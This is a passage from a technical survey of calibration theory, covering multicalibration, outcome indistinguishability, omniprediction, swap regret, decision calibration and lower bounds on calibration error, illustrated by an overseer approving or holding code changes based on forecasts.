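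Farina and Perdomo's other main result goes from forecasts to decisions, using Φ-regret, where Φ is any set of rules for replacing one action with another. Φ-regret is external regret when each rule in Φ replaces every action with a single fixed action, and swap regret when Φ contains every possible rule. Some sets between these two are also useful, and the rules can also depend on each case's features.

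Suppose the overseer best-responds to the forecasts. For each rule φ in Φ, the matching test compares the payoff of the overseer's action with the payoff of the action φ would substitute. The forecasts must be right about this difference on average. The overseer's action is already the best one according to the forecasts, so φ can improve the average payoff only if the forecasts are wrong about this difference on average. Regret for φ is therefore at most the multicalibration error on its test.

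The original example illustrates the bound. At a forecast of 70%, a review seems to be worth 1 point per change. Based on the forecasts, the rule "reject security changes instead of holding them for review" would therefore lose 40 points on the 40 security changes. It would actually gain 40, so the forecasts are wrong about the rule by 80 points. The regret is 40, which is within that limit.

This refines the older result that calibration implies low swap regret. The overseer's forecasts need to pass only the calibration tests that match the replacements the overseer cares about. This matters when the set of possible actions is so complex that no efficient algorithm can keep full swap regret low.

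### Who chooses the groups?

All these guarantees depend on a collection of groups that somebody has to choose. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that the guarantees cover only groups that people specified in advance or that the auditor happened to find. This matters in practice because many engineers struggle to define relevant groups by hand, according to *MCGrad* (2025), which describes a multicalibration method that Meta has used in production.

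One reply is to list as many groups as possible. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) describes this as common practice and proposes a measure based on the worst group, after allowing for random noise. Adding groups requires little extra data, since the error grows only with the logarithm of their number. But predictions may still be miscalibrated for a group that nobody thought to list.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' approach needs less foresight, because the user chooses a type of computation, such as small decision trees, and the algorithm searches all the groups that type can define. *MCGrad* also doesn't require users to define groups. But *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) warns that the groups an algorithm searches during training may not be the ones for which its forecasts end up multicalibrated. An overseer should therefore ask a vendor which groups the guarantee covers, not only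 which ones the software searched.

The groups can also come from the data. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) models the population as a mixture of underlying clusters and designs tests to protect them. These tests help only if the clusters are real. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* checks every subgroup in the dataset, using a Bayesian test that accounts for small samples. The method abstains when no forecast is consistent with all the subgroups. In the running example, each abstention would send a change to a human reviewer and lose 6 points.

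No collection of groups can solve the reference class problem where there are no data. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that groups can in principle shrink to single individuals, but an overseer cannot measure a frequency from one case. In the earlier example, no bot had ever changed the payment code. A forecaster can be multicalibrated on bots' changes and on changes to the payment code, and still assign any probability to the first change that belongs to both groups.

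Farina and Perdomo's result suggests that the groups that matter to an overseer are those they might treat differently, such as security code if rejecting those changes is a real option. This makes choosing groups more manageable, because the overseer can list them without guessing where the model is weak, as long as the data record which changes belong to each group.

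## 2021: forecasts that tests cannot tell from reality

Suppose an auditor receives a list of code changes, each marked "safe" or "unsafe". Either the marks record what really happened, or a computer generated them by marking each change safe with the probability the AI gave it. If the auditor can't tell which, the evidence gives them no grounds for rejecting the AI's forecasts. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at a conference in 2021, turns this idea into a definition that has multiaccuracy and multicalibration as special cases.

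A test A takes a case x and an outcome, and answers 1 or 0. Write y for the real outcome and ỹ for a simulated one, which is 1 with probability p(x). The forecaster is outcome indistinguishable for a collection of tests, with tolerance ε, if for every test in it

|Pr(A(x, y) = 1) − Pr(A(x, ỹ) = 1)| ≤ ε.

Both worlds draw cases from the same distribution, so a test can tell them apart only through the outcomes. For example, the forecaster rated 100 changes as 70% likely to be safe, but only 20 of the 40 security changes were safe. A test that outputs 1 when a change touches security code and is safe will output 1 for 20% of changes in the real world and 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% in the simulated one, a gap of 0.08.

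The definition adapts a central idea of cryptography, *computational indistinguishability*. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell samples of one from samples of the other. For example, a pseudorandom generator expands a short random key into a much longer string, which contains far less randomness than a truly random string but which no efficient algorithm can tell from one. The generator is a deterministic procedure that imitates randomness. Dwork and colleagues point out that forecasting does the reverse, using a random model to imitate a world that may follow complicated deterministic laws.

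These tests also differ from those in Sandroni's theorem, which an honest forecaster is likely to pass whatever the truth is, and which an ignorant forecaster can pass too. Here neither output counts as a pass, and a test only has to output 1 equally often in both worlds. The forecasts must therefore match the actual world, not just do as well as an honest forecaster would in the least favorable world.

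### Four levels of access

The definition gets stricter as the tests receive more information about the forecaster:

- **No access.** The test receives only the case and its outcome.
- **Sample access.** It also receives the forecast for that case.
- **Oracle access.** It can ask for the forecast on any other case, including invented ones.
- **Code access.** It receives the program that makes the forecasts.

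No-access indistinguishability corresponds to multiaccuracy. For any group S, one test answers 1 when a case is in S and its outcome is 1. How often it answers 1 differs between the two worlds by the group's share of all cases multiplied by its average forecast error. A forecaster who passes all such tests with a small enough tolerance is therefore multiaccurate.

In the other direction, each test defines two groups: the cases where it would output 1 if the outcome were 1, and the cases where it would output 1 if the outcome were 0. The gap is at most the sum of the average errors in these two groups. If neither error exceeds ε/2, the forecaster passes.

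Sample access corresponds to multicalibration in the same way, because a test can now also check whether the forecast has a particular value. Such a test exposes the multiaccurate forecaster who looked only at the first of ten automated checks. Suppose it outputs 1 when a change rated 100% likely to be safe proves unsafe. It then outputs 1 for 25% of changes in the real world and for none in the simulated one.

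The two conditions are equivalent, but their tolerances are very different. To guarantee calibration within 5 percentage points with ten forecast values and groups as small as a tenth of all cases, the proof requires a gap of at most 0.000025 on each test. The gap must be this small in the proof because a large error on a few cases barely changes how often a test outputs 1.

Oracle access allows new kinds of tests. For example, an auditor could take a change written by a bot, ask the AI to rate the same change under a senior engineer's name, and check whether changes whose rating would rise sharply are safe as often as the AI forecasts. The auditor must be able to query the AI after seeing the change. Dwork and colleagues show that studying the model beforehand and taking notes adds nothing to sample access, provided the collection of sample-access tests includes a version of each test for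 every possible set of notes.

Auditors usually look at many cases together, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the real outcomes on a list of m changes are replaced with simulated ones, one at a time. If no single replacement alters the chance that a test outputs 1 by more than ε, replacing them all alters it by at most mε. Keeping the gap below 0.001 on single changes is therefore enough to keep it below 0.1 on a list of 100, as long as the tests for single changes can carry out these replacements.

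*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same approach works for outcomes other than yes or no. A forecast of how many hours of downtime a change will cause could be a probability distribution, and the tests would compare real hours with hours drawn from it. The forecaster must provide more information than for a yes-or-no outcome, where the average determines the whole distribution. An average of one hour of downtime could mean one hour every time, or ten hours one time in ten and none otherwise.

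### Building a forecaster that passes

One algorithm works for all four levels. It generalizes the multicalibration algorithm, which corrects one group at a time:

1. Start with a forecast of 50% for every case.
2. Look for a test whose gap is larger than ε. Let Δ be how much more often it answers 1 in the real world than in the simulated one, which may be negative.
3. Add Δ/2 × (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)) to the forecast for each case x, cutting off results below 0 or above 1.
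4. Repeat until no such test remains.

The bracket in step 3 is 1 if the test outputs 1 only when the change is safe, −1 if it outputs 1 only when the change is unsafe, and 0 if the output is the same either way. In the security example, Δ is −0.08, so the forecast for security changes falls from 70% to 66%, and later rounds can lower it further.

Each correction lowers the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by at least ¾Δ². Nobody needs to know the true probabilities, because the Brier score falls by the same amount. The average squared distance is at most 0.25 at the start, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 133 when ε = 0.05.

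At the two lower levels, the finished forecaster is fairly small. Each correction adds two copies of a test and a little arithmetic, so after 133 corrections the forecaster uses at most about 400 times as many basic logical operations as one test.

The algorithm lets tests with oracle access query the current version of the forecaster, because the final version does not exist yet. This avoids circularity, but each correction must then contain a copy of the current version for every query its test makes. If each test makes 10 queries, every correction multiplies the forecaster's size by about 21, and after 133 corrections the bound on its size is more than 10¹⁷⁵ times the size of a test. In general, the bound is exponential in 1/ε².

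Each correction makes the forecaster's program longer, so tests with code access may take longer to run. If their running time can grow as any fixed power of the program's length, the bound is doubly exponential in 1/ε². The bound is much smaller if the tests can examine only a small part of a long program. None of these bounds depends on how complicated the real world is.

### Why the stronger levels are expensive

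Dwork and colleagues prove that some of this computation is unavoidable if counting cliques is as hard as many computer scientists believe. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all directly linked to one another, such as a group of people who all know each other. They assume that counting the cliques of size k in a network of n points takes at least about n^(αk) time, for some constant α above zero, even for algorithms that make random choices.

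The proof constructs an artificial forecasting task. Each case is a network and a clique size, and the outcome is a yes-or-no fact computed from the number of cliques of that size. Each size has its own test, which checks whether the outcomes are right. Counting large cliques directly would take too long, so each test uses the forecaster's answers about cliques one point smaller.

This works because if we count the cliques of size i − 1 among the neighbors of each point in the network and add up the counts, we count every clique of size i exactly i times. For example, four people who all know each other form four groups of three. Each person's acquaintances form three pairs who know each other, so the total is 4 × 3 = 12, which is three times the number of groups.

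A forecaster who passes the test for the smallest size must be right about most networks of that size. The test for the next size can then rely on those forecasts, so the forecaster must be right about most networks of that size too, and so on up to size k. Errors don't build up along the way because the answer for any network can be recovered from answers about random ones.

The forecaster therefore has to solve a problem that takes time n^(αk), although no test needs much more than n³ steps. The tolerance ε in this task is 1/(100k), so the exponent in the forecaster's running time must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. In the algorithm above, it grows as 1/ε². In cryptography, by contrast, producing an imitation that passes the tests usually takes only moderately more computation than running them.

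Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used by US courts, should at least be able to query the model, not just see its past predictions. Querying lets them run stronger tests with the same computing power. The theorem supports this in principle, but its outcomes encode clique counts, so it doesn't show how often queries would expose a flaw in a real model.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

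The events of October 2026 did not refute the clique-counting assumption, but they removed an important reason to believe it. Dwork and colleagues had cited proofs that a much faster way to find cliques would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and that a much faster way to count them would refute its counting version. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. ETH held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in n.

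OpenAI and Anthropic each found a faster algorithm. Anthropic's, in *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also counts the solutions. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that the new algorithms also refute the counting version of ETH.

This does not refute the clique assumption. ETH implied that finding cliques is hard, but a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. There is no known way to use the new algorithms to speed up the search for cliques in general. In *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), Molter discusses a proposal to assume directly that a related clique problem is hard. The new algorithms are not known to violate this assumption, which would still rule out finding cliques of size k in time n^(o(k)), where the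 exponent grows more slowly than k. Counting cliques is at least as hard as finding them.

However, the proposed assumption covers only algorithms that make no random choices, and Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires randomized algorithms to be slow too. Their result now rests on a separate assumption about cliques, which is plausible but unproved.

The 2021 paper also contains a hardness result that does not depend on ETH. It assumes that efficient randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The new 3-SAT algorithms are far too slow to refute this assumption. If it holds, there are forecasting tasks for which no efficient forecaster can pass all of a modest number of efficient tests with oracle access. But the tolerance in these tasks shrinks as the cases get larger, and the outcomes themselves may take exponential time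 to compute.

### Two models that pass the same tests

Detailed data can leave every case in a group of its own, as with Sam. Dwork and colleagues therefore looked for a standard that does not depend on what an individual probability is. Even if each case has a probability in nature, outcomes alone could not show whether these probabilities were fractions or all either 0 or 1.

Forecasts can pass every efficient test and still be far from the truth. Suppose half of all code changes are certain to be safe and the other half are certain to fail, but no efficient program can tell them apart. A forecaster who gives every change a 50% chance of being safe passes every efficient no-access or sample-access test, up to a negligible gap. A forecaster who knows which changes are safe, and says 100% for those and 0% for the rest, also passes, even though the two forecasts differ by 50 percentage points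 on every change.

A stricter definition would require that tests cannot distinguish the forecasts from the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues show that this requirement is too strong. One test compares a forecast p with the real outcome y and outputs 0 with probability |y − p|, and 1 otherwise. When outcomes are certain in advance, the test always outputs 1 if given the true probabilities, but only half the time if given forecasts of 50%. Forecasts can then pass this test only if they are, on average, within ε of the truth.

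An overseer with two working models is in a better position, because they can run both and find the changes on which the models disagree. Those changes form a group that a program can identify, so any disagreement suggests a new test. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* uses this to bring the models together:

1. Find the changes that the first model rates higher than the second by more than a chosen margin, and those that it rates lower by more than the margin. Take the larger of these two groups.
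2. Measure what share of the group is safe. Both models cannot match it, so at least one has an average error of at least half the margin.
3. Shift that model's forecasts for the group by its average error.
4. Repeat until the models disagree by more than the margin on only a small share of changes.

If 1,440 (72%) of the 2,000 changes that one model rated at 90% and the other at 60% prove safe, the first model's rating is 18 percentage points too high and the second's is 12 too low. With both ratings corrected to 72%, the overseer holds the changes for review, which earns 1.2 points per change with the payoffs used earlier. Trusting the first model and approving the changes would have lost 4 points per change.

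Each correction lowers one model's Brier score, so the process must end. If the margin is 20 points and the overseer tolerates larger disagreements on 5% of changes, the score falls by at least 0.05 × 0.2² / 8 = 0.00025 each time. Two models that start with scores of at most 0.25 therefore need at most 2,000 corrections, ignoring sampling error.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* concludes that individual probabilities are unknowable but contestable. Two people who share the same data cannot keep disagreeing about many cases, because their disagreement shows how to improve at least one of their models. This resembles Dawid's result that any two computable forecasters who pass every computable test must agree in the long run. Reconciliation needs only a finite amount of data, but there is less reason to think the resulting probabilities are correct. Both models may assign 72%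 to every change in a group where half the changes are certain to be safe and the other half are safe 44% of the time. Reconciling another pair of models might also produce different probabilities, and someone would then have to reconcile the two pairs.

Predictions can still disagree on a small share of cases after reconciliation, and Alfred at the rodeo may be one of them. According to Dwork and colleagues, Dawid considered nine conceptions of probability, including frequency, propensity and personal belief, and still found individual risk elusive.

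A model that passed every earlier test may also fail when the overseer starts recording something new about each code change, such as its author's past failures. New information can matter even if the existing data identifies each case uniquely. For example, everyone except identical twins has a unique genome, but it does not determine whether they will repay a loan. Dwork and colleagues show that when information is added, the algorithm can continue from the existing forecasts. Only a limited number of additions can expose large gaps between the forecasts and reality, because correcting each gap brings the forecasts measurably closer to the truth.

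## 2021 to 2026: one forecast for decision makers with different aims

A forecaster often doesn't know what its users could gain or lose. Suppose a vendor sells a game studio and a bank the same forecasts of how likely a change is to be safe. Both gain 10 points from running a safe change and nothing from rejecting a change, but the studio loses 10 points from running an unsafe one and the bank loses 40. The studio should approve changes with a forecast above 50%, and the bank only those above 80%.

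Machine learning practitioners usually train a separate model for each loss function, which specifies how bad each action is under each outcome. A model trained for one user can be of little help to another. In an example adapted from *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021), a change with a lines of tests and b lines of new code is safe with probability a/(a + b). The studio can approve whenever the score a − b is positive. But a change with 50 lines of tests and 40 of code scores 10 and is 56% likely to be safe, while one with 9 lines of tests and 1 of code scores 8 and is 90% likely to be safe. Converting the scores to probabilities won't help the bank, because the scores rank the changes in the wrong order.

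An omnipredictor is a single forecaster that serves a whole family of loss functions. Each user takes the action that would minimize their expected loss if the forecast were correct. They need no data to do this, and they do nearly as well as with the best rule in a chosen class. The true probabilities would achieve this for every loss function and every class of rules. Learning them is usually impossible, as *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes, so an omnipredictor only has to compete with the rules in its class.

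### Why multicalibration is enough

Suppose some rival rule uses a change's features to decide whether to approve, hold or reject it. The overseer ignores the rule and best-responds to the forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, and also right on average within each of the three groups that the rule would approve, hold and reject, then the overseer does at least as well as the rule:

1. The overseer's action depends only on the forecast, so calibration ensures that they earn, on average, what the forecasts imply.
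2. The forecasts are right on average within the rule's three groups, so the rule would also earn what the forecasts imply.
3. According to the forecasts, the overseer takes the best action on every change. The rule therefore can't earn more.

Calibration and multiaccuracy are enough for omniprediction, and *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) notes that this holds even for non-convex losses. However, the groups used for multiaccuracy depend on the outputs of the rival rules, so the forecaster needs to know something about its users' actions and payoffs.

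The original theorem in *Omnipredictors* avoids this requirement when actions are numbers and losses are convex, meaning that an action halfway between two others never costs more than their average cost. Suppose the overseer decides how many hours to spend testing each change, and a rival rule assigns h(x) hours to a change with features x. Consider the changes with forecast v:

1. Multicalibration for a class that contains h implies that h(x) is almost uncorrelated with the outcome among these changes. The rule gives safe and unsafe changes nearly the same number of hours on average.
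2. Because the loss is convex, giving all these changes the rule's average number of hours would cost almost no more than varying the hours as the rule does.
3. The average is a single action for the whole level set, and about a fraction v of these changes are safe. The best response to v therefore costs almost no more than the average does.

The theorem requires losses that are bounded and not too steep. It covers rival rules that are weighted sums of functions in the class. It does not extend to all non-convex losses, which need the additional tests described above.

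### The swap versions are equivalent

An omnipredictor need not be multicalibrated. Suppose there are 100 changes of each of these kinds:

| Author and code | Safe changes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human, security code | 0 | 12.5% |
| Bot, security code | 25 | 12.5% |
| Human, other code | 100 | 87.5% |
| Bot, other code | 75 | 87.5% |

The forecasts are calibrated, and they are right on average for bots, for humans and for each type of code. Overseers who follow them therefore do at least as well, whatever their payoffs, as they would with any rule that looks only at the author or only at the type of code. But with the payoffs used earlier, the overseer approves all 200 changes rated at 87.5% and earns 750 points. Approving the humans' changes among these and holding the bots' would have earned 1,150.

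This example adapts one from Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*. The better rule looks only at the author, but the overseer applies it only to changes with one forecast value. The paper considers an adversary who may choose a different rule from the class for each forecast value, and defines three goals:

- **Swap agnostic learning:** the adversary's rules can't achieve noticeably lower squared error than the forecasts.
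- **Swap omniprediction:** the rules can't achieve noticeably lower loss than best-responding to the forecasts, even if the adversary also chooses a different convex loss for each forecast value.
- **Swap multicalibration:** the rules have almost no correlation with the forecast errors.

These goals are equivalent, up to changes in the tolerances and in how large a weighted sum of rules the adversary may use. The proof is a cycle of implications. Swap multicalibration implies swap omniprediction because the argument about testing hours applies to each level set separately, so the rule and the loss can differ between level sets. Swap omniprediction implies swap agnostic learning because squared error is a convex loss.

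The remaining step is to show that swap agnostic learning implies swap multicalibration. If swap multicalibration fails, then on some level set a rule c with values between −1 and 1 correlates with the errors, so that c(x)(y − v) has an average of α > 0. Replacing the forecast v with v + αc(x) on that level set, much like a correction in the multicalibration algorithm, lowers the average squared error there by at least α². The forecaster therefore fails at swap agnostic learning too. So a forecaster who does well enough on squared error, against a different rule at each forecast value, also does well on every convex loss that meets the theorem's conditions.

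The stronger goals are no harder to reach in practice. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold point out that the 2018 multicalibration algorithm already achieves swap multicalibration, because it searches each forecast value separately. They leave open which condition exactly matches ordinary omniprediction.

Casacuberta and colleagues show that combining many multiaccurate forecasters can also achieve swap multicalibration. In the earlier example with ten automated checks, a forecaster that uses one irrelevant check has a Brier score of 0.5. Averaging nine forecasters that each use a different irrelevant check lowers the score to 0.28, because the average is much better calibrated. To make the forecasters varied enough, their algorithm requires each new one to be multiaccurate within the level sets of a weighted average of the previous ones.

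### U-calibration: low external regret for everyone

Kleinberg and colleagues set the more modest goal of keeping U-calibration error low. This error is the largest external regret that anyone with bounded payoffs could have after best-responding to the forecasts. When it is low, every such user does about as well as they would have with their best fixed action.

A good Brier score does not guarantee this. Suppose that half of 1,000 urgent repairs are safe, and a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% is right about 80% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. Its Brier score is 0.2, which beats the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The payoffs are:

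| Action | Repair is safe | Repair is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +9 | −1 |
| Reject | −9 | +1 |

An overseer who follows the forecasts earns 3,000 points, while approving everything would earn 4,000. The overseer loses out by rejecting the repairs forecast at 0%, because 20% of them are safe and, with these payoffs, it is worth approving any repair with more than a 10% chance of being safe. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no other bounded proper scoring rule solves the problem, since each has counterexamples.

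Calibration is sufficient for low external regret, but not necessary. Suppose 500 safe changes are followed by 500 unsafe ones, and the forecaster always announces roughly the share of changes that have been safe so far. Its forecasts stay at 100% for the first half, then fall slowly to 50% even though every remaining change is unsafe, so ECE is about 0.35. With the usual payoffs, the overseer approves about 88 unsafe changes, holds the next 245 and rejects the rest. The overseer earns about 0 points in total, the same as the best fixed action, which is to reject everything. As the sequence gets longer, the average external regret in this example goes to zero whatever the user's payoffs.

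A forecaster can achieve low U-calibration error on any sequence by randomizing. Any decision based on a forecast of a yes-or-no outcome behaves like a mixture of simpler decisions, each with two actions and a threshold. For each threshold, exponential weights gives a probability of acting as if the forecast were above it, and the forecaster draws a single forecast that exceeds each threshold with that probability. For example, if 80% of code changes have been safe halfway through a sequence of 10,000, the next forecast is at most 81% with probability 0.73. The expected U-calibration error over T forecasts grows only as √T, but the method uses no information about the code itself.

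An overseer has a reason to want low swap regret even without facing a strategic opponent. In the example with 500 safe and 500 unsafe changes, rejecting the changes held for review would have earned about 1,470 more points, and no opponent is needed to cause that loss. Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, recommend insisting on calibration where a strategic opponent controls the outcomes, but question its benefit for events like the weather.

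### Calibration decision loss: low swap regret for everyone

Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss is the largest swap regret that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could have after best-responding to the forecasts. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that a decision maker's swap regret equals the payoff they would gain from recalibrated forecasts. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that calibration decision loss is zero exactly when the forecasts are calibrated, but this does not imply that the loss can be estimated from a sample.

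In the online setting, an adversary can make the cumulative calibration error grow faster than √T. *Predict to Minimize Swap Regret for All Payoff-Bounded Tasks* (Hu and Wu, 2024) shows that calibration decision loss can still be kept to order √T log T, because most calibration errors don't affect any given decision.

Suppose a forecaster uses 100 evenly spaced values 100 times each, and every value is off by 10 percentage points. The cumulative calibration error over these 10,000 changes is 1,000. Now consider an overseer who earns 1 point for correctly guessing whether a change is safe. If the forecast is 20% and the frequency is really 10% or 30%, the overseer guesses "unsafe" either way and loses nothing. Only the 20 or so values within 10 points of 50% can lead to a wrong guess, and each costs at most 2 × 0.1 × 100 = 20 points. The total loss is at most about 400 points. The difference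 grows with longer records:

| Changes | Forecast values | Error of each value | Cumulative calibration error | Largest loss from wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |

The calibration error grows as T^(3/4), but the loss grows only as √T. Similar reasoning applies to other thresholds, and any decision with bounded payoffs is a mixture of threshold decisions.

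Against an adversary, the forecaster still has to keep the error of a value used n times to about 1/√n, the size of the sampling error in Hart's minimax proof. That proof used about T^(1/3) values to balance rounding against sampling error. Hu and Wu use about √T values, which makes rounding errors much smaller. Sampling errors add up to more in total, but they are spread over many values, few of which are close to any one threshold. Their method runs in polynomial time. No method can guarantee regret below order √T, because chance alone causes that much when the outcomes are fair coin tosses.

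Some users need a different kind of forecast, such as the median downtime a change will cause. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* gives the first method whose swap regret for median forecasts grows at almost the same √T rate. The method spaces its forecast values more closely when the outcome is more predictable.

### Decision calibration and outcomes with many dimensions

An overseer with only three actions and the usual payoffs can use forecasts that are inaccurate at some values, as long as the average forecast matches the share of safe changes in each of three groups: changes rated above 85%, between 60% and 85%, and below 60%. This condition is called decision calibration. It groups cases by the action the user would take and tests the forecasts only on those groups.

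If the forecasts pass these tests, the overseer has no swap regret. As in the argument about correlated equilibrium, an action that is the best response to each of several forecasts is also the best response to their average. Here, that average matches the share of safe changes.

*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* discusses a system that Wisconsin schools use to predict whether students will graduate on time. Officials act on three categories: high, medium and low risk of dropping out. Students in the high-risk category graduate at a lower rate than the others, and the system ranks the groups correctly. But it isn't decision calibrated, because graduation rates within the categories don't match the average forecasts.

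Decision calibration saves much more work when the outcome has many dimensions. Suppose a forecast gives separate failure probabilities for 20 services, each rounded to one of ten values. There are 10²⁰ possible forecasts, and few would occur twice, so the overseer could not compare them with observed frequencies. With three actions, the overseer needs only three averages for each service, or 60 tests in all. This assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each failure. If it is much worse for two services to fail together, the forecast must also include the probability that they do.

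A forecaster who doesn't know the payoffs must prepare for every set of groups that a user's payoffs might produce. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient way to do this in two dimensions. Each forecast is a point in a square, and the forecasts that lead to a given action form a polygon. With k actions, the polygons divide into a number of triangles proportional to k. A forecaster whose errors are small on average within every possible triangle limits every user's swap regret to order √(kT log T). The best previous bound was about k × T^(5/8) and needed exponential running time. The new rate is close to what a single user could achieve with Blum and Mansour's algorithm, which requires knowing the user's payoffs.

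With d dimensions, the regions become too complicated for this method to work well. Rivkin and colleagues instead list every way k actions could divide the possible forecasts. There are roughly T^(kd²) ways, but swap regret depends only on the square root of the logarithm of this number, which gives a bound of order d√(kT log T). The forecaster must know the largest number of actions any user has.

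For 20 services, three actions and 100 million changes, the bound is about 0.015 per change if we ignore constants. Foster and Vohra's calibration method would give about 0.43. But the new method would have to track about 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ divisions, which no computer could do. An overseer with many outcomes to consider should therefore tell the forecaster their payoffs if possible, since 60 tests would then be enough.

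These bounds probably have to depend on the number of actions. Hu and Wu's bound for a single yes-or-no outcome does not depend on it, but Rivkin and colleagues show that a similar result in higher dimensions would imply a breakthrough on calibration itself.

### Deference to an expert

Philosophers also ask what it means to defer to an expert. One traditional answer is the reflection principle, under which you adopt the expert's probability once you learn it. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* uses this principle to motivate calibration, which similarly requires observed frequencies to match predicted probabilities.

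The reflection principle doesn't fully work for modest experts, who are unsure whether their own opinions are the ones an expert should have. If you learn exactly what such an expert believes, you become certain of what the expert's opinions are, but the expert lacks that certainty. You therefore can't adopt all of the expert's opinions.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) define deference in terms of decisions. You defer to an expert if, for every decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert's opinions guide the choice as by choosing any option yourself. They prove that this is equivalent to total trust, which requires that, for any quantity and any number t, if you learn only that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t.

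For decisions that depend only on whether a change is safe, this is equivalent to having no external regret. For every t, the overseer must expect at least a fraction t of the changes rated t or higher to be safe, and at most a fraction t of those rated t or lower. Forecaster C meets both conditions, although its forecasts of 75% and 25% should be 90% and 10%, so following C is at least as good as any fixed action, whatever the payoffs.

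But Dorst and colleagues' account covers every decision, including choices between plans that depend on the forecast itself, such as "approve whenever C says 75%, and reject otherwise". An overseer who knows C's record expects this plan to do better than following C, which would mean holding the 75% changes for review, so they don't fully defer to C. Comparing the forecasts with plans like this turns external regret into swap regret. If experts are certain of their own opinions, total trust implies the reflection principle, and so agrees with calibration about what a forecast of 75% should mean. The two accounts differ for modest experts, who are uncertain of their own opinions, because we can trust them in every decision without obeying the reflection principle.

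Calibration also concerns frequencies over many cases, whereas deference depends on what a particular person believes and can apply to a single case. A forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever anyone believes. For example, forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, but an engineer who has read a change and thinks it is 90% likely to be safe should not defer to A's forecast of 50%.

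## 2021 to 2026: how much data calibration takes to achieve and to check

The number of rounds a forecasting method needs to become calibrated is different from the number of outcomes an overseer needs to check whether it is. Theorists have narrowed down the first number since 2021. Research on the second has shown that some useful measures of calibration cannot be estimated from any sample, however large.

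### How fast the error can fall

For more than twenty years, the best known guarantee against an adversary was a cumulative calibration error of order T^(2/3). The best known lower bound was of order √T, the error that chance alone causes when the outcomes are fair coin tosses.

It is hard to prove a higher lower bound because forecasters can reduce their calibration error by announcing probabilities they don't believe. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) describes two ways to do this. Suppose a million code changes arrive in 100 blocks of 10,000, and the chance that a change is safe is 1% in the first block, 2% in the second, and so on up to 100%. An honest forecaster makes a chance error in every block, and these add up to about 3,100. One who always says 50.5% ends with an error of only about 330, because the chance errors of different blocks mostly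 cancel.

The other trick is to cover up past errors. Suppose a forecaster has said 50% for a long run of changes whose safety was as unpredictable as a coin toss, and fewer than half of them were safe. If the next changes are certain to be safe, the forecaster can keep saying 50% until half of all the changes given that forecast have been safe.

Qiao and Valiant's adversary counters both tricks. The forecaster who says 50.5% has a very large error partway through, because few of the early changes are safe. The adversary can stop there and make every remaining outcome the same, which preserves at least half of the error. To prevent cover-ups, the adversary "sidesteps". If too many changes were safe during a run at 50%, it raises the chance to 75%, so that further forecasts of 50% only add to the excess. If too few were safe, it lowers the chance to 25%. Qiao and Valiant used these ideas to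 prove that an adversary can force every forecaster to an error of order T^0.528.

### The sign-preservation game

Their proof turns forecasting into a simpler game between two players, a pointer and a labeler, on a row of n empty cells. In each round, the pointer chooses an empty cell. The labeler may then erase any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right, and must write a plus or a minus in the cell. The pointer tries to maximize the number of signs left at the end, and the labeler tries to minimize it.

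Each cell represents a narrow range of probabilities. The pointer represents the adversary, who chooses the chance of the next event, and the labeler represents the forecaster, who rounds that chance down or up. Rounding down leads to a plus, which means the event happens more often than forecast at that value. If the adversary later chooses a lower chance, the forecaster can repeat the old forecast, which is now too high, and expect the excess to shrink. This is why the labeler may erase plus signs to the right of the chosen cell. By the same reasoning, it may erase minus signs to the left.

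With seven cells, the pointer can always save three signs. It starts at cell 4 and moves to cell 6 after a plus or cell 2 after a minus. It then moves one cell up after a plus or one cell down after a minus. The labeler can never erase a sign along the way. This simplest form of sidestepping saves only about log₂ n signs with n cells. Better strategies let some signs be erased in order to save many more.

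In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) let the pointer reuse erased cells and proved that this version of the game determines whether forecasters can beat T^(2/3). If the pointer could always save a fixed share of n signs in n rounds, forecasters could not beat T^(2/3), except perhaps by logarithmic factors. If the labeler can keep the number of saved signs down to order n^(1−ε), some forecaster has an error of order T^(2/3 − ε/18).

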